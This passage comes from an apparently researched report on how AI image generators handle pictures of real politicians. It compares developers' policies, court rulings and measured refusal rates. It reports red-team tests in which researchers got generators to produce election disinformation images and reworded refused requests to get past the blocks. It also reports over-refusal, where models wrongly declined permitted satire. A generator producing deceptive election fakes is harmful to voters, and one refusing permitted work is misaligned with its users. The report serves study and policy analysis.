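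OpenAI's red-line principles, which it places above the rest of its *Model Spec*, address elections more specifically. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the company committed not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two versions and found these principles unchanged. The 2025 text also had a detailed rule against content made to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but it allowed political content about any politician for a broad audience. The rule therefore allowed a harsh picture of a senator made for the general public but prohibited one designed to play on the fears of young voters.

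The reorganised document also has a passage similar to Jang's first step. According to that passage, a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgement for the person's and risks paternalism. The chat model is thus supposed to foresee hoaxes without mistaking harmless requests for them.

Models do not always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models did so, with each judged by a model from the same developer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average, with lower scores on some key rules, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 is now old and the test didn't involve images, but a policy that allows images of politicians and forbids manipulation depends on models following this rule.

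### The opt-out list

OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, as it stood in August 2025, invited "public figures" to join the opt-out list by filling in a form, while Jang had offered the choice to anyone the models can depict. If only public figures can use the form, OpenAI still has to decide who counts as one. A commenter on Jang's essay asked about opt-outs for "normal" people, and the page shows no reply.

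The burden of opting out falls on the politician, who has to know that the list exists, find the form and then do the same with every other developer that offers one. Two weeks after the launch, Kieran Lindsay, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, wrote in an article for UTS (2025) that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or to be unaware that they could. Lindsay inferred this from the large number of pictures then online, which is weak evidence. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people have joined the list, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

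The technology site BGR objected that the new rule made deepfakes too easy, and cited a fake video attacking the musician Kanye West that had used Scarlett Johansson's likeness. Johansson's complaint shows a problem with asking people to opt out. Many don't realize they object until they see the picture, after it has already spread.

An opt-out list protects only people who know to ask, which favours a president over a first-time candidate for county commissioner. A list drawn up by the developer has a similar gap, because it covers only people the developer has heard of, and OpenAI is unlikely to have heard of the candidate. An opt-out list at least lets the candidate ask to be added. A developer could also combine the two by starting with official lists of candidates and letting anyone else add their name. This would remove most of the burden of opting out for candidates on those lists,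 but it would also bring back the blocking of satire that OpenAI wanted to end.

Joining an opt-out list may not help the commissioner much, because misuse is more likely to start from an uploaded photograph. To block that, the developer needs software that recognises the commissioner's face, and OpenAI did not describe using any in 2025. An opt-out list would be a fairly respectable basis for such software, because people can consent to facial recognition when they sign up. OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers to build facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. A database of every politician's face, compiled without asking them, would not meet that standard.

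OpenAI's rules already gave uploaded photographs stronger protection. In 2025 it told users that they may not edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. A user therefore needed permission to alter a senator's official portrait, but not to generate an image by typing the senator's name. If OpenAI could enforce this rule, it would protect the commissioner more than the list does, but software can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it consented.

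Letting political figures opt out also creates a political problem, because office-holders who dislike being mocked can block satire of themselves. If only one candidate in a close race opts out, users can make pictures of only the other, which is as lopsided as if the developer had favored one of them.

### Opt-in likeness in Sora

In autumn 2025, OpenAI required people to opt in, rather than opt out, before its Sora video app could use their likeness. The press sometimes reported this the wrong way round. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* said that celebrities had to opt out, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described an "opt-in model for likeness", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces sweeping new copyright rule for Sora 2*. Sora did launch with an opt-out rule for copyrighted characters, which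 may explain the confusion. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* noted that OpenAI had criticised opt-out schemes for training data for presenting "significant implementation challenges".

OpenAI justified the stricter rule by citing the realism of video and sound. This argument has some merit, since a forged still can place a senator next to a criminal, but a forged video can show the senator confessing in their own voice, in words viewers can quote. However, the difference is one of degree, because stills from the 2025 generator could also pass for photographs.

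Opt-in also answers Jang's objection to deciding who is important enough, because everyone gets the same protection without asking. In that respect it is better than the opt-out list, and it suits the commissioner particularly well. But it would restrict the uses that Jang defends in the rest of the argument. Few politicians would register to let strangers mock them, and those who registered would presumably want friendly videos.

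The rule also worked only as well as the software that enforced it. Within weeks of the launch, OpenAI tightened its controls after the actor Bryan Cranston and the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA complained about videos of real people.

The opt-in rule did not cover the dead. When OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr., it said in a joint statement with his estate that there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over the use of their likeness. Representatives could ask OpenAI to keep someone out of Sora. Fortune (2025) noted that it was unclear how the company would tell a public figure from a historical one, or whether each family would have to apply separately. Sora users could therefore show a dead president saying things he never said until his family objected, but they could not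 depict a sitting president, whose conduct voters have to judge, unless he opted in.

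## The case for few limits, and what blocking costs political speech

In August 2024, xAI gave its chatbot Grok an image generator that would draw nearly any politician, while DALL·E 3 still refused to draw them. Elon Musk, who owns xAI and the social network X, called Grok "the most fun AI in the world!" *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X's chatbot* (Goldman, 2024) reports that users soon made pictures of Donald Trump as Rambo and of Musk taking part in a school shooting. Developers who take this approach block very few images themselves and leave users, platforms and the law to deal with the rest.

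### Why leave most pictures to the user

Mocking the powerful is one of the oldest uses of political speech, and US law protects it strongly. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a famous preacher could not collect damages for the distress a crude parody had caused him, because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. The same is true of a picture of Trump as Rambo, but a reasonable viewer might believe a photorealistic picture of a senator accepting an envelope of cash if they didn't know the event was invented.

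Some satire has to look real, however, which is the best argument against expecting satirists to make do with drawings. A fake campaign advertisement is funny because it looks like a real one, and a developer that turns it into a cartoon removes that resemblance.

Supporters of few limits also point out that people faked photographs long before AI, and that few expect the maker of a photo editor to check whose face is on the screen. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if generators added nothing to what a patient person could do with an editor, blocking them would not hinder satirists. Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, observes that AI lowers the barriers to making things, which could release a great deal of creative expression and also raises the risk of misinformation.

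A better argument is that the harm comes from presenting a picture as true. A fake presidential handshake on a birthday card deceives nobody. After the 2020 US election, a film used surveillance footage of ballot drop boxes to support false claims that "ballot mules" had stuffed them with fake votes. The distributor later apologised and withdrew the film, according to Connecticut Public (2024). The footage misled people without AI or a politician's face, so no rule on image generators would have stopped it, though a rule on what people may post could have.

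But a rule on posting applies only after the picture exists, and it works only if the platform enforces it. Elon Musk controlled both Grok and X, and in 2024 he was campaigning for Donald Trump.

Finally, a block on one service may send its users to another. In October 2025, CJR reported a test in which the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked six generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. ChatGPT's image generator depicted about half of them. Meta's depicted everyone except the singer Taylor Swift, and Grok depicted everyone, though neither produced a good likeness of Zohran Mamdani. Users refused by ChatGPT could therefore get most of the same pictures elsewhere within minutes. They still had many alternatives a year later, when Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election*, repeated their spring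 tests on six generators and found real safety improvements at only one company.

These tests show that alternatives exist, but nobody appears to have measured how many people use them after a refusal. The existence of alternatives would also be an argument against almost any limit, including xAI's own. For example, people can find tools elsewhere that undress a real person in a photograph, but xAI still decided in early 2026 that Grok should not do this.

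### Grok's rules from launch to late 2026

xAI did not build Grok's first image generator. It used FLUX, a model from Black Forest Labs, a German startup that had launched only two weeks earlier. GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?* noted that xAI had not published detailed content rules, so users had to discover the limits by trying. When Goldman tried, Grok would not show Kamala Harris in handcuffs, but it did show Barack Obama in a coffin and Joe Biden kneeling before Trump. It is hard to think of a principle that would separate these pictures. In a separate test that year, Grok refused none of the 60 election requests that researchers first gave it, according to The Independent's *X’s AI tool Grok lacks effective guardrails preventing election disinformation*.

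The company's written policy has become stricter since then. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) let people use the service "as you see fit" if they obeyed the law, harmed nobody and respected its guardrails. It forbade defamation and told users not to mislead anyone about the source of an image. The service now belongs to a company called SpaceXSI, whose *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, is longer and omits "as you see fit". It forbids deceptive impersonation, fabricated endorsements and evidence, and the removal of provenance marks. Neither version mentions elections, candidates or political figures.

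The 2026 policy also forbids portraying a person "in a false light". In US privacy law, this means a misleading portrayal that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, even if it does not damage anyone's reputation. Read literally, the rule covers the senator with the envelope and much satire. This makes SpaceXSI's written rules on deception about as broad as OpenAI's. The clearest difference between the two written policies is that only OpenAI's bans political campaigning.

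SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, put the legal risk on users. Users are responsible for what they make, promise that they have any consent needed for material they upload, and agree to cover the company's costs if their use leads to a claim against it. These terms do not cover Grok on X, the version closest to a large political audience, which falls under X's own terms.

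The limits that followed the scandal over sexualised images barely restricted political images. In January 2026, after Grok users had undressed women and children in photographs, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. X also blocked users from generating such pictures where they are illegal, and xAI restricted image tools to paying subscribers. As described in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), the measures protected politicians no more than anyone else. They may still block an occasional joke. In 2024, Grok users could generate images of Trump and Harris eating ice cream in their bathing suits, but someone who tried to edit photographs of the two that way might now get a refusal.

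Political pictures were a small part of what Grok was producing at the time. AI Forensics (2026), a Paris non-profit, collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. More than half showed people in minimal clothing. About 6% showed public figures, and roughly a third of those were political, or about 400 pictures. That was a holiday week with no major US election near, so the proportion may have been quite different in October.

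### Models that anyone can download

FLUX was also available outside Grok as an open-weight model. Developers who release models this way give up nearly all control over individual pictures, but other people can study the model, adapt it and run it in private, and no single company decides what they may generate.

Some of these developers forbid deception. The original licence for Stable Diffusion, from 2022, prohibits using the model to spread verifiably false information with the aim of harming others. But Black Forest Labs released one of its first FLUX models under Apache 2.0, a general software licence with no rule about deception.

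Even the stricter kind of licence is hard to enforce. It gives the developer grounds to act against someone who breaks it, but the developer never sees the request or the picture, and a person who posts an anonymous hoax is unlikely to mention which model they used. A licence may influence a company that builds a product on the model and has a reputation to protect, but it will do little to stop an individual.

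Open-weight models weaken the arguments both for and against blocking, because determined hoaxers and satirists can download one. For better or worse, blocking mainly affects people who lack a suitable computer or the patience to set up such a model.

### The measured cost of caution

OpenAI's tests of its March 2025 image generator provide the best published figures on the downsides of caution. OpenAI measured how adding refusals by the chat model changed the results for three sets of requests.

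| Requests | Safe results, before and after adding chat refusals | Free of over-refusal, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| From hired testers trying to break the system | 95.5% → 97.1% | 94.1% → 85.6% |
| Written by software to probe each policy | 96.9% → 97.5% | 89.9% → 83.0% |
| Modelled on everyday use | 92.9% → 93.2% | 99.6% → 99.3% |

If OpenAI calculated both shares over the same conversations, the chat model wrongly refused about five permitted requests for every unsafe picture it prevented with the hired testers' requests. The ratio was more than eleven to one with the software's requests and about one to one with everyday requests.

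These figures cover every topic, from weapons to sexual images, not just politics. They also measure the effect of one extra layer of caution, a much smaller step than blocking every politician. Political satire probably resembles the first two sets more than the third, because it often puts a named person in an insulting or violent scene.

The results by topic support this. Adding chat refusals to the hired testers' requests for erotic pictures lowered the share free of over-refusal by only 2.8 points, from 91.2% to 88.4%. For violent, abusive and hateful pictures, the drop was more than four times as large. OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish graphic violence from violence with a creative purpose, or bullying from self-deprecating humour. A model can usually identify nudity from the request, but identifying a joke requires information about who is making it and for whom.

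None of this shows whether the extra caution was worth it. Losing five jokes may be reasonable if it stops one convincing hoax, but not if it only stops a picture in bad taste. OpenAI's measure of safety counts any violation of its policy, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Campaigns' own AI advertisements

Politicians themselves have taken up AI imagery, mostly video. In autumn 2025, former governor Andrew Cuomo opened his general-election campaign for mayor of New York with an advertisement that used AI to show him driving a subway train and washing a skyscraper's windows. His rival Mamdani asked whether a fake Cuomo might be better than the real one. In the same week, Trump posted an AI video mocking Democratic leaders. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had signed a law against deceptive election deepfakes a year earlier, answered with videos of an oafish JD Vance.

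By 2026, AI-generated content had become a routine way to attack political opponents. The Texas Tribune (2026) described candidates in the Texas primaries using AI to mock one another, and PolitiFact found that both parties there did so. By May, Wesleyan University researchers who track political advertising had identified 33 advertisements made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million in spending. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the count at 164 in early September, with spending just under $80 million. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) reported 220 advertisements and $137 million by 11 October.

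The known AI advertisements account for less than 1.4% of total spending on campaign advertisements, which Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, puts at more than $10 billion. The researchers warn that they miss many AI advertisements because no federal law requires sponsors to disclose their use of AI. In the September count, 69% of the advertisements had no AI disclaimer.

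Some of these advertisements are plainly satire. The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes one in which Newsom operates a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks the next governor. In Texas, the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton released an advertisement in which his opponent, James Talarico, rewrites the Book of Genesis and draws in a Bible with crayons. Dale Leal notes that the words came from Talarico's real remarks, but the scene is absurd, and a notice about AI appears after 20 seconds. Talarico called such videos misleading and said he had tried to ban them as a state legislator.

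Other advertisements are harder to call jokes. In Michigan, a political action committee made a fake family photograph of the Democratic candidate Abdul El-Sayed with a controversial podcaster and four women in face veils. The group disclosed the use of AI both in text and aloud, and defended the advertisement as based on El-Sayed's own statements and published reporting. In Kentucky, the Democrat Zach Dembo complained that an advertisement had lied about his appearance as well as his record.

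A rule against depicting real politicians would stop both Newsom's machine and El-Sayed's family photograph. It would also currently affect Republicans more, because pro-Republican sponsors made 80% of the advertisements in the September count and pro-Democratic sponsors made 11%. Supporters of few limits can argue that a seemingly neutral block would mostly silence Republicans, while supporters of blocking can reply that allowing the images mostly helps them. The counts do not include which generators the sponsors used, so they cannot be used to estimate how many advertisements a block at any one company would have prevented.

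### What a judge made of California's laws

California's Assembly Bill 2839 led to the fullest court ruling so far on this kind of speech. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts videos as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI copy of Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Newsom cited the video when he signed the bill that September, but the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) notes that legislators had introduced it months before Kohls made the video.

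The law applied to pictures, video and sound that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. In the 120 days before an election, it banned spreading such material if it showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not and was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. Anyone who received the material could sue. Satirists could publish if they added a disclaimer, but Kohls's lawyers object that the required text was too large to fit on his videos (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024).

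Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suspended the law within weeks in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). He struck it down on 29 August 2025, after the satirical website The Babylon Bee and others had joined the case. In his final ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he applied strict scrutiny, under which a law that singles out speech by its content survives only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez agreed that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, but he found that the law restricted far more speech than it needed to.

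Judge Mendez objected that the California law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. The law also went beyond the old free-speech exceptions for defamation and fraud. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was injured, whereas the California law required only that harm be reasonably likely. Mendez also found the law too vague, and Kohls's lawyers report that the state could not say whether his video violated it. They quote Mendez as writing that compulsory disclaimers would "kill the joke". He preferred that people answer fakes with fact-checks and speech of their own.

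A companion law, Assembly Bill 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. X and others challenged it, and Mendez ruled against the state earlier that August, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports that he based the ruling on Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for much of what their users post.

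California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. Two free-speech groups support the satirists in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) supported California in the lower court. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. Elsewhere, most states' laws on AI in political advertising were still on the books in October 2026. Solender counts four states that prohibit some deepfakes in political advertisements and 27 more that require disclosure. Kohls has also sued over Minnesota's law.

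### Why these rulings do not bind a developer

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a user has no constitutional claim against OpenAI if it refuses to generate an image of the president. The amendment may even protect the refusal. The companies and satirists challenging Assembly Bill 2655 argue that the bill interferes with platforms' decisions about what to carry, and a law that forced developers to generate images of politicians would be open to a similar objection.

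A developer's block also restricts a speaker less than a state's ban does. Someone blocked by Midjourney can use Grok or draw the image by hand, while someone who broke California's law with any tool could have faced damages. This difference shrinks when most large developers adopt the same block, as they did in 2024.

The case against California is still useful for writing a developer's policy, since its central question was whether a narrower rule would be enough. A block on every image of a politician does poorly by that standard because it covers even paintings and birthday cards. OpenAI's rule against using a likeness in ways that could "confuse authenticity" does better. It also avoids the one-sidedness that Mendez found in the state law, since it covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, but it is almost as vague as that law.

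### Fakes that are not jokes

Most of this defence concerns satire, but a realistic fake can spread without being satirical. Blocking a fake surveillance picture of someone stuffing a drop box, for example, would not suppress any humour. Perez, a critic, told Connecticut Public he could imagine such pictures spreading quickly and stirring strong feelings about whether an election was honest, though he expected more people to look at them critically now that they know about AI.

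Supporters of few limits can reply that a rule about politicians' faces would not stop that picture, since there is no politician in it. They can also argue that the sponsor of a televised fake is usually known and the target can respond. When AI advertisements in Georgia showed the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments, he called them a step towards "the destruction of truth in political debate" and demanded that they come down. The second argument is much weaker for an anonymous picture that appears two days before the vote.

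Supporters of few limits can also point to PolitiFact's conclusion that AI did not define the 2024 campaign, although the blocks then in force may have been part of the reason. The 2026 midterms are a fairer test of fewer limits, but in late October Dale Leal reported that the electoral and social effects of the new advertisements were still unknown.

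## What each developer allows in late 2026

The three positions, as written, have become more similar since 2024. None of the policies and licences in the table below bans all depictions of politicians. Most of the developers rely instead on general rules about deception, consent or harm.

Users may have to look in several places for the rules. Microsoft has a content policy for Image Creator, but the rules on uploaded photographs are in Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions*. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers many of the company's products, and Adobe (2026) has a single set of guidelines for all its AI features. Meta published a statement on the 2026 elections, but Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found nothing in it about safeguards for Meta's generators.

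In the table, "unsaid" means the documents named in the first column have no specific rule. The last three rows describe licences for downloadable models, and the same companies may set stricter terms for their online services.

| Developer and documents | Real political figures | Election rule | Editing uploaded photos | Consent mechanism | Provenance mark | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
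| OpenAI (usage policies, November 2026; image guide, July 2025) | Adults allowed, but no unconsented likeness that could "confuse authenticity" | No campaigning at scale, election interference or discouraging of voters | Only with the explicit consent of the person shown | Opt-out form for public figures | C2PA metadata and SynthID watermark | Restricted or terminated access |
| Google (policy, December 2024; undated help pages) | Unsaid | No misleading claims about democratic processes made to deceive | No use of a person's image without consent | Complaint afterwards, with a selfie check | SynthID watermark | Notice, then limits on AI products or the Google account |
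| Microsoft (undated policy and FAQ) | Unsaid | No intentionally deceptive content about elections | Only with the consent of the people shown | Celebrities may ask for limits | Visible watermark and C2PA metadata | Temporary suspension, then a permanent one |
| Meta (public statements, mid-2026) | No violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people | General ban on election interference, nothing on its generators | Unsaid | Instagram opt-out, dropped in July 2026 | Unsaid for its generators | Unsaid |
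| xAI, now SpaceXSI (policy, August 2026; terms, October 2026) | No deceptive impersonation or "false light" | Unsaid | User must hold any consent needed; no sexualised edits | User's promise only | Users may not remove marks; type unsaid | Suspension or termination |
| Midjourney (guidelines, September 2026) | No harmful, offensive or inflammatory images | No images for campaigns or to influence an election | No edits that could lead to harassment or harm | Unsaid | Unsaid | Time-out or ban, without refund for misuse of the editor |
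| Adobe (guidelines, May 2026) | Unsaid | Unsaid | No violation of privacy or publicity rights | Unsaid | Content Credentials | Disabled account |
| Stability AI (Stable Diffusion licence, 2022) | No false information meant to harm | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Developer may restrict use |
| Black Forest Labs (FLUX licence, 2024) | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid |
| Alibaba (Qwen-Image licence, August 2025) | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid |

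### Elections, consent and penalties

Midjourney has the broadest election rule, which bars even honest campaign posters. OpenAI forbids campaign messages only when someone produces them at scale, but a reader could easily miss this because it is explained on a separate help page. Bernard noticed that OpenAI's formal policy bans any use for political campaigning, while its election statement seems open to some uses by campaigns.

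OpenAI's written rules have changed less than its software. Its usage policies already included the likeness clause in October 2025 and the ban on campaigning by November. When ChatGPT began to draw scenes of election interference as cartoons a year later, the company was adding a safeguard under existing rules. OpenAI warns that a cartoon made to discourage voting still breaks its policy.

Google and Microsoft forbid deception about elections but allow honest campaigning. Both rules depend on the user's intent. Adobe and SpaceXSI have no election rule, so they would have to treat a fake photograph of ballot fraud as misleading content or fabricated evidence.

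The consent mechanisms differ more. Microsoft lets "living artists, celebrities, and organizations" ask it to limit images associated with their names. "Celebrities" presumably includes a president but probably not a candidate for county commissioner. Microsoft promises not to identify faces in uploaded pictures, so it has no obvious way to apply a limit on a senator's name to an uploaded portrait of the senator. For video, it avoids this problem by refusing uploads that contain realistic faces.

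Google relies on complaints. Its enforcement page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists using someone's image without their consent as an example of misuse. Taken literally, this would cover nearly every picture of a politician that a stranger makes, including many that Gemini produces on request. A person who objects to such a picture can fill in a form, but they must be an adult, sign in with a personal account, pass a selfie check and upload an example. Software then rejects the complaint if it finds that no Google model made the picture.

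Google's complaint procedure gives the commissioner the same rights as the president, unlike a blocklist or Microsoft's offer to celebrities. But candidates must first find the fake and then take the selfie themselves, perhaps in the last week of a campaign. Google may then restrict the account of the user who made the fake. Complainants cannot use the form to request the picture's removal, and Google does not update them on its investigation.

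Most large developers attach some provenance mark, such as C2PA metadata (a signed record of how a file was made) or SynthID (an invisible watermark that Google developed and OpenAI adopted in 2026). Microsoft also puts a visible mark in the corner of each image. Szutiak's *Gemini pozbywa się ograniczenia. Ale nie każdy skorzysta* reports, however, that some Gemini users can now remove the visible mark from their images.

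Adobe commits less firmly to labeling edited photographs than fully generated images. It automatically applies Content Credentials, its C2PA-based label, to pictures made entirely with its Firefly generator. Under its guidelines, it "may" attach the label to content that a user has only modified with AI. Yet a real photograph of a senator with one object added could be more convincing than a wholly invented scene.

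Google's penalties could harm a user the most, because many people keep their email and documents in the same Google account. Microsoft suspends repeat offenders automatically and lets them appeal a permanent suspension. Midjourney threatens to ban anyone who misuses its photo editor, without a refund. Its founder, David Holz, said in 2022 that the company banned people every day, according to PBS's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump*, though he was talking about offensive content in general. None of these policies states how many violations lead to a ban.

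Alibaba released Qwen-Image under Apache 2.0, the same general software licence that Black Forest Labs used for one of its first FLUX models. For services inside China, Chinese law covers some of what the licence leaves out. Since January 2023, services that edit faces have had to prompt users to inform the person shown and get their consent. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-made pictures, visibly and in the file's metadata. These duties apply to companies that serve the public in China, so they don't cover a campaign volunteer in Ohio who downloads Qwen-Image and runs it at home.

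### What the generators would draw

Adobe's software can be stricter than its written guidelines, which don't mention presidents. In October 2025, a customer complained on the company's forum that Firefly had rejected a request because it named a president, and blamed liberal bias. In the same thread, *Limitation of Adobe Generative AI User Guidelines*, a volunteer expert replied that Firefly blocks likenesses of all notable people, "regardless of side". The volunteer wasn't speaking for Adobe, but the explanation fits Firefly's earlier behaviour. In April 2024, The Stack's *Adobe's new generative AI model won't give you an image* reported that Firefly would not show Donald Trump fighting a boxer, even though users could by then upload a photograph to guide the composition.

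Adobe has a commercial reason for this caution. It sells Firefly as "commercially safe" and offers some customers protection against intellectual property claims over images Firefly generates. An advertiser who uses a real person's face without permission may be sued, so blocking famous faces makes the product more attractive to businesses.

In the Tow Center's protest test of October 2025, Grok drew all fifteen public figures, Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, and ChatGPT drew about half. CJR reports that Gemini had been among the strictest until that month, when a new release began to allow realistic pictures of Joe Biden, Trump, Elon Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo. Sora showed only people who had registered their likeness and whom the user had tagged.

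OpenAI's written policy allowed images of any adult public figure who had not opted out, but ChatGPT refused to draw roughly half of those tested. Some of them may have opted out, or the protest may have made refusals more likely. ChatGPT did draw JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the New York mayoral candidates. The sample also included technology leaders and other celebrities, so the refusal rate for politicians alone may have been lower.

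The test covered only fifteen people in a fairly mild scene, a protest. A generator that shows a senator holding a placard might still refuse to show the same senator taking a bribe. Even if the Tow Center had chosen the fifteen at random from all public figures, seven or eight successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about a quarter and three quarters. The date also mattered, since Gemini would have looked much stricter a month earlier. OpenAI closed Sora, the strictest product in the test, on 26 April 2026.

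A later test used a more harmful kind of picture. In late October 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator had produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. This is compatible with the failure rate of under 1% that OpenAI measured for ChatGPT Images 2.5, because a picture may convey a false claim without breaking the policy as OpenAI applies it.

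### From blocked to allowed

In mid-2024, users could not make pictures of Biden or Trump with DALL·E, Firefly, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini or Meta AI, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Midjourney Thinks Donald Trump is President*. When the reporter asked for a president without naming one, DALL·E drew generic men who could have been actors, and Firefly drew a varied group of invented presidents. Some blocks extended beyond the candidates. OutKick's *Meta AI Creates Image Of Female Soldier On D-Day* describes an early test where Meta's generator failed to produce even George Washington.

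By October 2025, three of those five tools had started drawing many politicians: ChatGPT (which had replaced DALL·E with a newer generator), Gemini and Meta AI. Firefly still seemed to refuse. Microsoft's position is harder to determine because its Image Creator now offers a newer OpenAI model alongside DALL·E 3 and a Microsoft model, but Microsoft can add its own checks to OpenAI's models.

However, developers have become stricter about some uses of photographs. xAI's January 2026 limit on sexualised edits also applied to paying subscribers on X, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

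Meta tried to allow more than its competitors and had to back down. On 7 July 2026 it launched Muse Image, a generator that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. The people tagged were not notified and had to opt out to prevent this, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called this an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA wanted Meta to ask for consent first, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised all Instagram users to opt out.

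Meta dropped the feature after three days, according to CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026). OECD's *Meta Withdraws AI Tool Over Instagram Photo Privacy Backlash* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged failing to meet privacy expectations.

The feature would have mattered most for minor politicians. Most candidates have a public account with many photographs, and tagging it would have supplied a face that the generator might not otherwise be able to reproduce. The reversal prevented this, but it did not address pictures of a president whose face the generator can already reproduce.

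### Better checks, politics or competition

One explanation for the loosening is that better checks have made it unnecessary for developers to block images of real people. OpenAI's published test results offer some support for this, but they don't establish that its checks can recognise political deception, and NewsGuard's result suggests that they often let it through. There is even less evidence for the other companies. Bernard found that Google's elections page does not include specific safeguards against deceptive pictures from Gemini, and Meta's statement does not cover its own generators.

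Political pressure is easier to document. In October 2024, a writer for the conservative site RedState found that Microsoft's tool would make pictures promoting Harris for president but not Trump. The article, *Microsoft AI Censors Creating Donald Trump-Supporting Images* (2024), presents this as clear bias. But the tool may have used an older blocklist that didn't include Harris, who had become the candidate only that summer. Even so, any company with such a block risked this kind of complaint.

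Bernard also describes AI companies as on the defensive against accusations from the right, and recalls that Trump threatened Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with prison after Zuckerberg donated to support election infrastructure in 2020. Technology companies also came under pressure from a Democratic senator, Mark Warner, who wrote to them in March 2026 to recommend measures against deceptive election content.

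CJR suggests that politicians also influence the rules in a different way, by using AI videos of themselves, which makes it easier for companies to justify removing protections. That may have helped Google and Meta, but if Cuomo's advertisement is the example, it can't explain OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI had changed its rule about six months before the advertisement.

The order of events is consistent with competition among developers. Grok began to draw nearly any politician in August 2024, OpenAI relaxed its rule in March 2025, and Google followed that October. PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Image Model Puts Instagram to Work* reports that Meta was under pressure to show revenue from its AI investments when it launched Muse Image, with planned capital spending for 2026 nearly twice the previous year's. None of these companies appears to have said that a competitor's rules led it to change its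 own, and a shift in the political climate could have produced the same sequence.

Adobe's case slightly favours competition over fear of bias complaints as the main reason developers relaxed their rules. Adobe faced the same kind of complaint about bias as Microsoft, yet Firefly was apparently still refusing to draw the president nine months after Trump returned to office. If fear of such complaints were the main cause, Adobe should have relaxed its rules too. The difference makes sense if developers mostly follow their customers, because businesses pay Adobe for pictures that won't get them sued, while Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini compete for people who want a picture of almost anything. However, this evidence comes from only one company and a forum thread.

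## Did the blocks hold in the tests of 2024?

In 2024, before most developers relaxed their rules, several groups tried to get past them. Most testers acted like someone trying to deceive voters, asking for damaging pictures and sometimes rewording requests that a generator refused. How often they succeeded depended on the generator and on how they defined success.

### Forty requests on four generators

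The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) ran the best-known of these tests in February 2024 and published it in March. Its researchers wrote 40 requests about the coming US presidential election. Half were for images of Joe Biden or Donald Trump in a compromising situation, such as an arrest, a hospital bed or a secret meeting with foreign agents. The other half were for scenes that could support claims of election fraud or voter intimidation, such as ballots in a dumpster. The researchers tried every request on Midjourney, OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio, for a total of 160 runs.

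Each run had two rounds. In the first, the researchers submitted each request in plain wording. They then had a day to practise common evasions on unrelated requests. In the second round, they made five reworded attempts at each original request, seeking a more realistic picture, or any picture if the generator had refused, and kept the best result.

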